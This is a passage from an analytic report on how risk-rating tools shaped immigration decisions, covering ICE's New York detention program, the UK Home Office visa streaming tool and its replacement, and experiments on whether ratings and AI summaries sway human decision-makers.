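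His lawyers had ICE's records, which the New York Civil Liberties Union had sought in a freedom-of-information lawsuit. David Hausman, a doctoral candidate in political science at Stanford, compared decisions before and after June 6, 2017. The table uses the figures in Hellerstein (2020), *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, and combines people released outright with those offered bond.

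| People arrested | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,946 of 13,532 (29%) | 113 of about 6,900 (under 2%) |
| Those the program rated low risk | 409 of 874 (47%) | 12 of 322 (4%) |

ICE replied much as IRCC does. A deputy director of the New York office swore that the office had no such policy and that officers considered each person individually. He added that 2,108 of the 2,477 people the office arrested in the 2019 fiscal year had criminal convictions or pending charges, and that more people nationwide were missing their hearings.

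Judge Alvin Hellerstein was not persuaded. ICE had not argued that either trend changed abruptly around 2017, and the evidence showed that it was arresting more people without criminal records. ICE's lawyers also noted that the program was referring more cases to supervisors, but this did not explain why the supervisors released so few people. The judge wrote that ICE "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". On March 31, 2020, he issued a preliminary injunction barring the New York office from applying stricter practices than it had before June 6, 2017.

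Both sides accepted that officers had to consider each person individually, so the main dispute was whether a blanket policy existed, a question suited to this evidence. Courts had inferred policies from numbers before, and Hellerstein cited a case in which a regulator claimed to have departed from its schedule of fines in only 8 of more than 300 cases. He refused to order anything on a separate claim that ICE was ignoring detainees' disabilities, partly because the detainees had no data on it.

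A changing mix of cases weakens the Canadian comparisons, but the figures for low-risk people also avoid this problem. ICE might have started arresting more dangerous people, but that would not explain why it stopped releasing those its own program rated low risk. The detainees' lawyers later reported in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction* (Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues, 2020) that in June 2017 ICE also appeared to have made low-risk ratings harder to get. It now gave 14 points to anyone who had entered the country without inspection, when 10 were enough for a high-risk rating. This strengthens the comparison, because people still rated low risk had passed a stricter test and one would expect officers to release a larger share of them.

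Canada's overall refusal rates come nowhere near this. Officers still approved about half of study permit applications in 2020, so nobody could infer a policy of refusing everyone. Critics of the British system could compare refusal rates by colour rating. A comparable Canadian case would need refusal rates for similar applications with and without a risk indicator, or by triage bin, but IRCC does not keep overall statistics on its indicators.

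The New York figures were also limited, because they showed that officers had probably stopped making individual decisions but not that the software was responsible. In an email announcing the 2017 changes, ICE said the program would now comply with President Trump's executive orders on enforcement. Officers could have been following the program, the orders or their managers, and the judge did not have to say which. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of ICE's New York data, blames officers for manipulating the tool through blanket detention of low-risk people.

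The figures also did not prove that any particular person should have gone free. An immigration judge considered Velesaca's case in March 2020 and refused bond because of his history of drunk driving. He might well have stayed in detention even if an ICE officer had considered his case carefully at the start.

### What changed after the injunction

ICE asked the judge to modify the injunction, lost, and appealed, but withdrew the appeal in October 2020, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. Meanwhile, it gave officers a worksheet to record their decisions. Belsher and colleagues quoted an ICE manager's testimony from that November: "we didn't change any practices. We only added the worksheet." The program still could not recommend release, officers still considered its advice, and nobody was assigned to review the completed worksheets.

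The two sides settled in March 2022, so no trial decided whether the policy had existed. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022), ICE admitted no wrongdoing but agreed not to adopt a blanket no-release policy in New York. The terms were to last three years. ICE did not have to restore the program's ability to recommend release, but it had to remind officers that release was always an option in these cases and that the program "is not the final decisionmaker".

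ICE also had to send the detainees' lawyers all the worksheets each month and a spreadsheet each quarter showing each person's risk scores, the program's recommendation, whether the officer and supervisor agreed with it, and the final decision. The lawyers could then calculate how often officers departed from the program's recommendations, which nobody outside IRCC can do for its risk indicators. The officer had to note the main reasons and the completion time on each worksheet, but the settlement did not require a start time.

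## The United Kingdom's visa streaming tool and its withdrawal

In Britain, unlike in Canada, outsiders could compare refusal rates by risk rating. From 2015 to August 2020, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used a streaming tool to rate visa applications red, amber or green, and a government inspector published how often officers refused applications with each rating. Campaigners used such figures in a court challenge in 2020, but the Home Office withdrew the tool before a judge could assess that evidence.

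### How the tool rated an application

An applicant filled in a form online, then gave fingerprints and supporting documents at a visa application centre. Junior Home Office staff entered the details into a computer system, and the tool gave the application a colour rating. An officer who knew the rating then decided the application.

At first the tool was a decision tree, as Bolt (2017), in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, explained. David Bolt was the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who examines the Home Office's work and whose reports go to Parliament. From early 2018 every application went through a third version, a database that gave points for various factors and added them up. Bolt (2020), in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, lists the factors:

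- the applicant's nationality
- a year of data from Immigration Enforcement, another part of the Home Office, on the immigration problems it linked to particular groups of applicants
- local risk profiles, which could include the applicant's occupation or sponsor
- other details, such as age, reason for travel and travel history

Small changes to the tool could have large effects. Staff in Croydon, south London, told inspectors that someone had once temporarily deleted a single question, and some applications that would normally have been rated green were rated amber.

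The Home Office also kept an unpublished list of nationalities it considered higher-risk. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that anyone with a listed nationality automatically received a red rating. Digital Freedom Fund, which helped pay for the legal challenge to the tool, writes only that this "appeared" to happen to some nationalities. Bolt described nationality as one score among several. All three accounts could be right if a listed nationality carried enough points to make an application red by itself.

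An immigration exception in the Equality Act 2010 allows a minister to authorise closer examination of applications from particular nationalities. The Home Office relied on such an authorisation, which also set out how a nationality could get onto the list for closer examination. One way was through a high number of "adverse events", which included overstaying and unauthorised work, but also refused visa applications.

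### What each colour meant for the officer

The rating affected how long an officer was supposed to spend on an application and whether a manager had to approve the result. The table shows the targets for visit visas in Croydon. The minutes are based on an assumed working day of seven and a half hours without breaks.

| Rating | Decisions a day, 2017 report | Decisions a day, 2020 report | When the rating required a manager's approval |
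|---|---|---|---|
| Green (low risk) | 75 (6 minutes each) | 54 (8 minutes) | To refuse, unless checks or other information had raised a concern |
| Amber (medium risk) | 35 (13 minutes) | 27 (17 minutes) | Never |
| Red (high risk) | 25 (18 minutes) | 22.5 (20 minutes) | To grant |

Amber and red applications also needed extra checks, which the Home Office calls enrichment. An officer might verify a document, telephone an employer or interview a sponsor in the UK. But staff at all four centres that inspectors visited in 2019 felt that managers were reluctant to let them delay decisions for further checks.

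These targets are better evidence than the Canadian 11-minute average, but they don't show how long officers took. Between June and October 2016, Croydon officers averaged between 34 and 76 visit decisions a day. In Istanbul the average later rose to 137, or just over three minutes each. Managers there said they had borrowed staff and some people may have worked slightly longer days. Even so, Bolt thought three minutes left little time to consider the evidence, especially in amber and red cases.

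Istanbul also had a "Super Green" category for applications in which the Home Office said "limited or no judgement was required". Junior decision-makers could handle 100 of these a day.

The approval rules made it easier to follow the tool's rating than to depart from it. An officer who refused a red application or granted a green one could usually move on to the next file, while an officer who did the opposite had to satisfy a manager. This gave officers who were short of time an obvious reason to follow the rating. If the ratings are good, such rules are a sensible way to use managers' limited time, because decisions that go against the ratings are more likely to be mistakes.

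### Refusal rates by colour

Bolt obtained figures for the visit visa applications that Croydon decided in January and February 2017:

| Rating | Applications | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.64% |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.92% |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.41% |

Officers refused red applications about 14 times as often as green ones. In August 2019, Croydon staff told Bolt that, for visitors from Africa, officers granted 99.5% of green applications and 55% of red ones.

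Officers granted about half of the applications rated red, so the rating clearly did not mean automatic refusal. It is harder to tell whether the colour influenced their decisions. If the tool was good at predicting which applications were weak, red applications would have a much higher refusal rate than green ones even if officers never saw the ratings. The extra checks would widen that gap, because an officer who telephones an employer will sometimes discover that the job doesn't exist.

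A higher risk rating did not always mean a lower grant rate. Among people applying to settle in the UK, Croydon granted 72% of red applications and 62.5% of amber ones in the same two months. Bolt gave no totals for these applications, so the difference may be due to chance.

Testing whether colours swayed officers would require changing an application's colour without changing the application itself. This happened by accident in Croydon, when the missing question turned green applications amber. If officers had refused more of those applicants than similar ones the week before, that would have been good evidence that the rating, or the extra scrutiny that came with it, changed decisions. The staff who described the episode to inspectors mentioned only the additional work.

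In September 2018 the Home Office reviewed Indian applications and found that officers had granted 65% of those rated red and 88% of those rated amber. It concluded that the streaming criteria "could be tighter". The department was judging the ratings by decisions that officers had made after seeing them. If officers were deferring to the ratings, the tool would have looked more accurate than it was.

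### Whether the rating became the decision

In 2017 Bolt warned of "a risk that the streaming tool becomes a de facto decision-making tool". He was particularly worried about green applications, which officers decided at 70 to 75 a day and nearly always granted. UK Human Rights Blog reports that Foxglove, one of the organisations behind the court case, cited him as having found that the tool had already become a de facto decision-making tool, although he had warned only of a risk.

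Bolt was concerned about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and discount the rest. Managers told inspectors that the rating was only an indicator of risk. But Bolt found that when inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them. This is more persuasive evidence than the refusal rates because it shows people treating the colour rating as a reason for the decision.

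The officers' notes did not help the Home Office either. Inspectors sampled 40 visit visas that Croydon had granted and judged the notes on 25 of them incomplete or generic. Thirteen Croydon notes used nearly the same template, which recorded the rating and said the officer had considered the applicant's circumstances, without mentioning any of them.

One of the template notes was wrong. A man had applied to spend three months with his British wife, who was supposed to pay for the trip but had little more than £400 in her account. The officer granted the visa, recording an amber rating and the note "Level 2 Enrichment completed". When inspectors asked what this check had involved, the Home Office admitted that nobody had carried it out. Kémy Adé's refusal letter in Canada contained a similar assurance, but nobody has established what the officer did in her case.

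The Home Office strongly rejected the 2017 warning. Two years later, after watching and interviewing officers, Bolt was confident that they did not automatically refuse red applications. He saw one officer grant two linked red applications after checking evidence of the applicants' work and income. But he thought it "less clear" that officers were judging every green application on its merits, given daily targets, a grant rate of nearly 100% and limited checking by managers. Some officers complained that reliance on the tool was "dumbing down" their job.

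The best evidence that officers had stopped making decisions themselves concerned people who got visas, and they had no reason to sue. But quick approvals can still be unfair to other applicants. An applicant rated red had to convince an officer, who then had to convince a manager, while one rated green with the same bank statement may not have had to convince anyone.

### How a rating could sustain itself

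Campaigners also alleged that the tool had a feedback loop, meaning that past ratings led to refusals that then justified the same ratings.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and that 50 in each group would break the terms of their visas. Country A is on the Home Office's list, perhaps because of a forgery ring some years ago, so the tool rates all its applicants red. It rates all of Country B's applicants green.

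Officers spend a long time on each file from Country A. They refuse 40 of the 50 applicants who would have broken the rules, but also 95 honest applicants whose papers contain innocent discrepancies. They read Country B's files quickly and refuse 10 of the 50 applicants from there who would have broken the rules, and 19 honest applicants. The Home Office later identifies half of the people who get in and break the rules.

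| | Country A (red) | Country B (green) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would break the rules | 50 | 50 |
| Rule-breakers refused | 40 | 10 |
| Honest applicants refused | 95 | 19 |
| Breaches recorded after arrival | 5 | 20 |
| Total problems recorded | 140 | 49 |

If the Home Office lists any country with at least 100 recorded problems per 1,000 applicants, Country A will again be rated red next year and Country B green. In the records, applicants from Country A look almost three times as risky as those from Country B, although the true rates are identical. Most of the problems recorded against applicants from Country A are refusals of honest people.

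The loop depends on counting refusals as problems. If the Home Office counted only breaches after arrival, it would record 5 for Country A and 20 for Country B, and the ratings would tend to correct themselves.

This can happen even if officers are neither lazy nor prejudiced. They could read every file from Country A attentively and make up their own minds, yet still find more discrepancies there because they looked harder. Proof that an officer had genuinely considered each red application would therefore not answer the complaint.

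The feedback loop that campaigners described was plausible, since refusals did count as adverse events, according to UK Human Rights Blog. But the campaigners do not seem to have had figures showing that any particular nationality stayed on the list because of it. The blog also likens the tool to reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts itself through trial and error. Bolt describes a simpler system, a scoring database that staff updated, but quarterly updates can also create a feedback loop.

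### The claim against the Home Office

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, brought the challenge with support from Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology. According to Digital Freedom Fund, they first spent a long time finding out how the tool worked. The Home Office confirmed in a letter to Foxglove that nationality was "one of the relevant factors".

JCWI filed the claim in June 2020, according to *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020). It asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful and stop the Home Office from using it pending a proper review. Because the claim challenged the whole system, JCWI did not have to prove an error in one person's file.

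The main ground of JCWI's challenge was direct race discrimination under sections 13 and 29 of the Equality Act, according to *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an announcement by Monckton Chambers, where two of the charity's barristers practise. The Guardian reported that JCWI planned to compare the tool to an earlier visa system, according to a summary by the immigration news service EIN. In 2004 the House of Lords had ruled that British immigration officers at Prague Airport discriminated against Roma travellers by treating them less favourably than others.

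The Home Office could argue that a minister had authorised it to differentiate by nationality. According to UK Human Rights Blog, Foxglove countered that the authorisation allowed only more rigorous examination. If a red rating also made an officer more likely to refuse an application, nationality was affecting the decision itself, which no minister had authorised.

This argument made the officer's independence part of the government's defence. The Home Office had always insisted that the tool only sorted applications and that human caseworkers decided them. Under the approach in *Haghshenas*, an officer's name on the refusal might have been enough to show that a caseworker had made the decision. But an officer who decides an application personally can still give weight to a colour rating based partly on nationality, so the Home Office would presumably have needed evidence of how officers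 used the ratings.

Foxglove's evidence on this point was suggestive but not conclusive. It relied on Bolt's warning and on the gap in success rates between red and green applications. A good predictor or more thorough checks could also have produced that gap. UK Human Rights Blog makes the gap look slightly larger by comparing the 2019 grant rate for green applications (99.5%) with the 2017 rate for red ones (48.59%). The 2017 rate for green applications was 96.36%.

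The other main ground was irrationality. JCWI argued that it made no sense to treat a nationality as risky because officers had refused many of its applicants, when the rating was partly the reason for those refusals. This seems the stronger argument, because a judge could have tested it by reading the rules for the list, without deciding what officers were thinking. Foxglove also complained that the Home Office had not carried out the legally required data protection impact assessment.

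### The letter of 3 August 2020

On August 3, government lawyers wrote to Foxglove that the Home Office would stop using the tool on August 7 "pending a redesign of the process". According to Monckton Chambers, the redesign would consider "issues around unconscious bias and the use of nationality", and the Home Office undertook to assess any new system's effects on equality and data protection and to disclose the results. It intended to finish the redesign by October 30. In the meantime, it would sort applications by "person-centric attributes", meaning facts about the individual applicant, and ignore nationality.

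Government lawyers denied that the tool was discriminatory. The Home Office rejected Foxglove's description of it as "speedy boarding for white people", according to BBC News' *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions* (2020). In a statement quoted in Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020), the department said that it had already been reviewing the tool and wanted to make its processes "even more streamlined and secure". It also agreed to look at unconscious bias, which was not an admission of bias but suggests that the department was not sure there was none.

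No court ruled on whether the streaming tool discriminated, whether the feedback loop existed or whether officers were following its colour ratings.

The campaigners described the outcome as a win in court. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* (2020) calls it "the first successful judicial review of a UK government algorithmic decision-making system", but also says that the Home Office "caved in" before the case could be heard. JCWI called it the UK's first successful court challenge to such a system, according to SCL's *Home Office to change visa streaming algorithm* (2020). Monckton Chambers' phrase, a "successful legal challenge", is more accurate, because JCWI got the halt it had asked for but not the declaration.

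The claim probably caused the withdrawal, despite what the Home Office said about an existing review. The next chief inspector, David Neal, reported that senior managers acknowledged the legal challenge had made them reconsider. They also told inspectors that the pandemic was a convenient time to change systems because few people were applying for visas. A government may settle because it expects to lose, or because fighting is expensive or would mean disclosing documents. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about how the tool affected officers, and later claimants can't cite it as a precedent.

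### What replaced the colours

The Home Office suspended the tool on August 6, a day earlier than it had promised, and introduced a manual system. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, describes how it worked. Staff looked for four things on the application form:

- travel to the UK or Ireland, or residence in certain other European countries, in the past five years
- a trip costing no more than 10% of the applicant's annual income
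- two years of work by the applicant or whoever was paying
- a planned stay of less than a month

An application that met at least three of these conditions was "non-complex" and went to a junior decision-maker. The rest were "complex" and went to someone more senior. None of the conditions mentioned nationality, but people from rich countries would find some of them easier to meet. A £2,000 holiday is within the 10% limit for someone earning £20,000 a year, but not for someone earning £5,000.

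According to Neal, in October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination, though he also mentions that it updated such a list in April that year. In November 2021 the department introduced a partly automated version, the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS). When inspectors examined CARS a little over a year later, it had 41 profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent applications to senior decision-makers. The profiles combined nationality with other facts, so they were narrower than a simple list.

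Some profiles were still broad. One covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visit visa at a particular place. The Home Office justified it by saying that about 6% of people who fitted the profile had claimed asylum after receiving a visa. The profile did not specify any checks for officers to make.

The feedback loop may have survived in a weaker form. A nationality could join the new list because of asylum claims or because officers had refused many of its applicants under the rules on deception. Officers need firmer grounds to refuse someone for deception than for an unconvincing travel plan, so suspicion alone should lead to fewer of these refusals. But staff who check more documents find more forgeries. In Croydon, CARS sent enough applications for checking that staff identified 80 to 100 forgeries in one week. If the Home Office compares nationalities by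 the number of forgeries it finds, it needs to account for how thoroughly it checked each nationality's documents.

### Whether the new routing swayed officers

Neal was much less worried about officers' independence than Bolt had been. Inspectors sampled 100 applications from around the world, and in 81% of them they found no sign that the routing had influenced the decision. Officers told inspectors that they didn't look at the CARS result, and one said, "I wouldn't waste my time looking". Neal concluded that officers were generally deciding applications on their merits.

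In the other 19%, officers had written that they took the routing result into account. They explained that this was a standard line and meant only that they had noted whether the case was complex. The Home Office added that the note helped show that someone of the right grade had decided the application. The officers' explanation may well be true, but if they can write a stock sentence about the routing without being influenced by it, they can also write that they considered the applicant's circumstances without having done so.

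Officers also knew that inspectors were watching them, and few would admit to letting a computer decide. Managers were less consistent. One told inspectors that CARS did not dictate the outcome, but others wanted officers to see the risk information because they might make the wrong decision without it. Both positions are defensible, but the risk information can only prevent a wrong decision if it can change what an officer decides.

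Another manager said of the streaming tool, "Under the old system, red was refuse and green was issue," and added that routing "doesn't influence the decision as much as it used to". This account contradicts the Home Office's position in 2020, and "as much" implies that routing still has some influence under CARS. However, it is one person's recollection, and Croydon's figures show that about half of the red visit visa applications were not refused.

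Junior decision-makers were still under pressure to meet a target of 40 to 50 completed applications a day. They could grant a visa or pass the case to a senior colleague, but cases they passed on did not count towards the target. An officer with doubts about a non-complex application therefore had a small incentive to grant it. Passing on an application usually meant a delay for the applicant. Of the applications received on November 1, 2022, about 66% of those that junior staff passed on took more than 15 working days, compared with 7.5% of those that stayed non-complex.

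Staff had also developed unofficial rules. At one centre, officers had to refer every first-time traveller from Africa to a senior caseworker, and Neal could not identify a legal basis for this. Another kept its own notebook of risk information, some of it about characteristics protected by equality law, and nobody had assessed its effects. Staff at one centre ignored the software's non-complex rating for applications from certain places and sent them to senior officers. Officers and managers were using independent judgment, but not always in ways that helped applicants, and people can still apply similar rules themselves after a discriminatory tool is removed.

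### Later tools and later law

The Home Office has also used triage outside the visa system. One tool helps it decide which couples to investigate for suspected sham marriage. The legal charity Public Law Project threatened a court challenge, arguing that couples including Greeks, Bulgarians, Romanians and Albanians failed the triage disproportionately often. In *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*, the charity also alleges that officials did not manually review every "fail", contrary to the department's policy.

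The charity argued that if that was correct, the Home Secretary had unlawfully handed the decision to investigate to an algorithm. Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office algorithm for detecting sham marriages breaches public sector equality duty* reports that the argument relied on section 48 of the Immigration Act 2014, which gives that decision to the Home Secretary, acting through her officials. This is a clearer test of delegation than the streaming tool would have been, because a court would not have to decide how carefully an official had thought about a case if no official had looked at it.

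Another system, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends which people immigration enforcement staff should deal with and what action to take. The Home Office says that an official reviews every recommendation. But officials must give a written explanation only when they reject a recommendation, and can accept one with little more than a click, according to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained and publicised in 2024.

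Requiring officials to give reasons only when they reject a recommendation works like the streaming tool's approval rule, because it makes accepting take less effort than rejecting. A court could later read the reasons for every rejection, but it could not tell from the file whether an official who accepted a recommendation had studied the case for an hour or clicked at once. Requiring a sentence of explanation for both would remove the difference in effort, although officials might soon use a stock sentence for acceptances.

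The Home Office has since turned to software that summarises asylum cases, which it planned to introduce in January 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026).

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has meanwhile relaxed the general restrictions on making important decisions about people entirely by computer, but it requires safeguards such as a chance to contest the result. It counts a decision as fully automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. That wording could help someone who suspects that an official merely clicked to accept a recommendation. But the Act doesn't define how much involvement is meaningful, so a claimant would face much the same problem of proof as the Canadian applicants.

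For some applicants, the government no longer relies on officers' judgment. CARS managers told Neal's inspectors that they eventually wanted to use the Immigration Rules, which ministers lay before Parliament, to allow closer scrutiny of some nationalities. In March 2026 the Home Secretary went further and used the rules to bar citizens of Afghanistan, Cameroon, Myanmar and Sudan from getting student visas. The Home Office estimated that over 18 months this would prevent about 4,300 visas and 1,300 asylum claims, which implies that most of the students turned away would not have claimed asylum.

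Seven students, including two Sudanese doctors with places at Oxford, challenged the ban in a case the High Court heard in July 2026. Steyn (2026) sets out their arguments in *R (Sadat & ors; Farah & ors) v Home Secretary*. One group argued that it was irrational to choose countries by their "Conversion Rate", a figure the Home Office used in selecting the four nationalities. Both groups argued that the Home Secretary had fettered her discretion to make exceptions. They did not need to investigate how any officer had weighed an application, because the new rule requires an officer to find a Sudanese student ineligible however carefully the officer reads the file.

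## Experiments on whether ratings and summaries sway decision-makers

The judge in *Mehrara* called it speculative to claim that Chinook had limited the officer's discretion, and a single file will rarely prove that it did. Researchers can test for influence across many files by randomly varying what decision-makers see and comparing their decisions.

Much of this research concerns automation bias, which is undue reliance on a system's output. For example, an officer might accept a high-risk rating even though the applicant's bank records contradict it. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a first value. An officer who sees "high risk" before opening a file may revise that view while reading, but not by enough. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's prior views and discounting it otherwise. An officer who already distrusts applicants from a certain country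 might accept high-risk ratings for them and question low ones.

### Advice that fits what people already think

The experiments usually cited are by the public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc. They gave members of the Dutch public a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it, and varied whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But this comparison shows only that the source of the advice made no difference, and participants could have relied too heavily on both sources.

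In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again regardless of whether a person or an algorithm had made it. This pattern did not appear in a later experiment with civil servants. The researchers suggested that a recent Dutch scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had made officials more alert.

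Dutch police officers followed advice selectively in *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a realistic mock predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations didn't affect their trust. An officer who accepts advice only when they agree with it is still, in a sense, using their own judgment, but the advice won't correct their prejudices.

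EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, describes a larger experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received advice from a program designed to be fair and others from a discriminatory one, and both groups were equally likely to follow the advice. The fair program reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. The participants were not visa officers, but the result is discouraging for any department that relies on staff to notice when a rating treats some nationalities unfairly.

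### Real decisions about bail and university places

One randomized trial took place at real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A risk assessment tool recommended either cash bail or release on a signature, and judges saw its recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that seeing the recommendation made judges 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it.

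The judges agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases even when they had not seen its recommendation. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of deference, because a person and a tool with similar information will often reach the same answer independently.

The trial also shows how a department could overlook a tool's influence if it compared only overall rates. Judges imposed cash bail in 26% of cases with the recommendation and 25% without it, but the counts in the paper show that two opposite shifts nearly cancelled out. When the tool recommended cash bail, judges imposed it in 52% of cases if they saw the recommendation and 43% if they did not. When the tool recommended release, they imposed cash bail in 11% of cases if they saw the recommendation and 15% if they did not. The judges' decisions did not become more accurate overall.

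Admissions officers at a selective American university seem to have been harder to sway. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models that predicted admission about equally well but gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale of one to ten. For each of 19,545 real applications, they chose at random which model's score the officers saw. Where the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

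The researchers could rule out an average effect of more than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so the trial could have missed an effect that improved their chances by a quarter. Lee and colleagues also point out that a null result could mean either that the officers gave the scores little weight or that they relied on them but ignored small differences. The two scores differed by only 1.5 points on average.

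The university also presented the scores as a rough guide to where officers should focus, and never used them as a cut-off. The Home Office's red, amber and green ratings, by contrast, came with time targets and rules about when an officer needed a manager's approval. Officers who could freely ignore a score might well behave differently if they had to justify ignoring it.

Research on courts has mostly found small effects too. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of mainly American research, concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and finds no sign so far that judges use them as a shortcut. It also notes that workload affects how people respond to such aids. The findings may therefore not apply to officers who decide dozens of visa applications a day.

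### What happens when the advice is wrong

A tool can have a small effect on decisions on average but a large one when it makes a mistake. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs in social services* with 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the benefit rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot with each question. The researchers varied the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

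Caseworkers working alone were right 38% of the time on the questions for which the researchers had prepared wrong suggestions. A correct suggestion from the chatbot raised this to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%.

The caseworkers could not tell how good their chatbot was: the correlation between its accuracy and their opinion of it was 0.04. They also rejected a lot of good advice, answering only 65% of the hard questions correctly even when the chatbot was always right.

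Taking an online quiz differs from deciding a case. Only four of the questions used to measure the effect of wrong suggestions were easy, and the researchers asked participants not to look anything up, whereas a visa officer can check an applicant's bank statement. But checking takes time, and an officer has to suspect a mistake before looking for it.

A tool's influence can also be beneficial. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomized trial (N = 4,681) that gave child protection workers an algorithm's output while they chose which cases to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and notes of the workers' discussions suggest that the algorithm led them to pay more attention to other information. A tool can therefore change decisions by making people think harder.

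### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The trial closest to immigration officers' work tested summaries instead of ratings. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a language model that summarizes asylum interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer. The department ran two eight-week pilots in 2024. The group using the summaries had 60 officers in the first pilot and 45 in the second, and the comparison group had 15 in each. The officers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. They came from two units, which the Home Office chose for their availability, and the evaluation does not describe randomly assigning officers to the groups.

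Officers with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts, by their own records. This implies that the average time fell from about 72 minutes to 49.

Technical specialists checked every summary before an officer saw it and found that 9% were inaccurate or left out information. They withdrew those summaries, and officers handled the cases in the usual way. This protected the asylum seekers, but the pilots therefore could not show how officers would have used the faulty summaries. The benefits experiment suggests that a tool does the most harm when its output is faulty.

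Only 26 officers responded to a survey after the first pilot. Of these, 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information, and 23%, or about six people, were not fully confident in them. Some officers said in interviews that they saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript to find the information.

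The Home Office also examined the decisions themselves, but its checks could have missed a substantial influence. Reviewers assessed a sample of decisions from each group and found similar quality. The department compared outcomes only for the most common nationality and found no significant difference, but acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test every characteristic. If officers granted about half the claims, even a comparison of all the cases, 334 in one group and 95 in the other, could easily have missed a 10-percentage-point difference in grant rates. A comparison limited to one nationality would be less precise.

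The Home Office interviewed officers to find out whether they relied too much on the summaries. None felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions or could do so. They may have been right, but a summary can influence people without their noticing. The evaluation recommended further monitoring and a full evaluation after deployment.

### A test an immigration department could run

An immigration department could test officers' independence more directly by using old files. Suppose it takes 45 closed applications, many of them borderline, and asks 100 officers to decide each one again in the time they would normally have. Each officer sees 15 files without a rating, 15 with a green rating and 15 with a red one. A computer assigns the ratings at random, so some files ketheir original rating and others get an altered one. Each officer reads a file only once, and about 33 officers decide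 each version of it. A false rating harms nobody because the applications are already closed.

In Canada, the department could add or remove a risk indicator instead of changing a colour. It could test a summary by inserting a mistake and counting how many officers catch it.

Here are some invented refusal rates for two departments that run this test:

| | No rating | Green rating | Red rating |
|---|---|---|---|
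| Department A | 40% | 39% | 41% |
| Department B | 40% | 28% | 52% |

Department A's officers refuse nearly the same share of the same files whichever colour they see, which would indicate that they decide independently of the rating. In Department B, the colour alone changes the refusal rate by 24 percentage points. This conclusion depends on the altered ratings, which are random and so carry no information about the applicant. Department B's average refusal rate is 40% with or without ratings, so comparing only the totals, as in Dane County, would miss the effect.

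Each percentage in the table would be based on 1,500 decisions, roughly enough to detect a difference of five percentage points. A much smaller test could find no significant difference even if the ratings affected the office's decisions.

An officer could pass this test without considering the applications, by refusing every file unread, whether it was rated red or green. The department should therefore also vary the evidence. In the file of Salma, the invented pharmacy assistant, the price in her father's contract for the sale of the van could cover the whole bank deposit in some copies and less than half of it in others. Officers who are considering her application should respond to that price but not to the colour of the rating.

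Officers who know they are taking part in a test may read more carefully than usual, so a finding of influence would be more convincing than a finding of none. Their reliance on a tool may also change as they get used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments in which people see a tool's output repeatedly. A department that claims its training protects officers from influence could test them before and after the course.

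A department could hide the rating at random in live applications, as in Dane County. IRCC already does something similar when it sends some model-approved visitor visa files to officers who don't know about the approval. Deliberately giving a live applicant a false red rating would be hard to defend. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing between two scores, neither of which they knew to be worse.

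### From an average to one refusal

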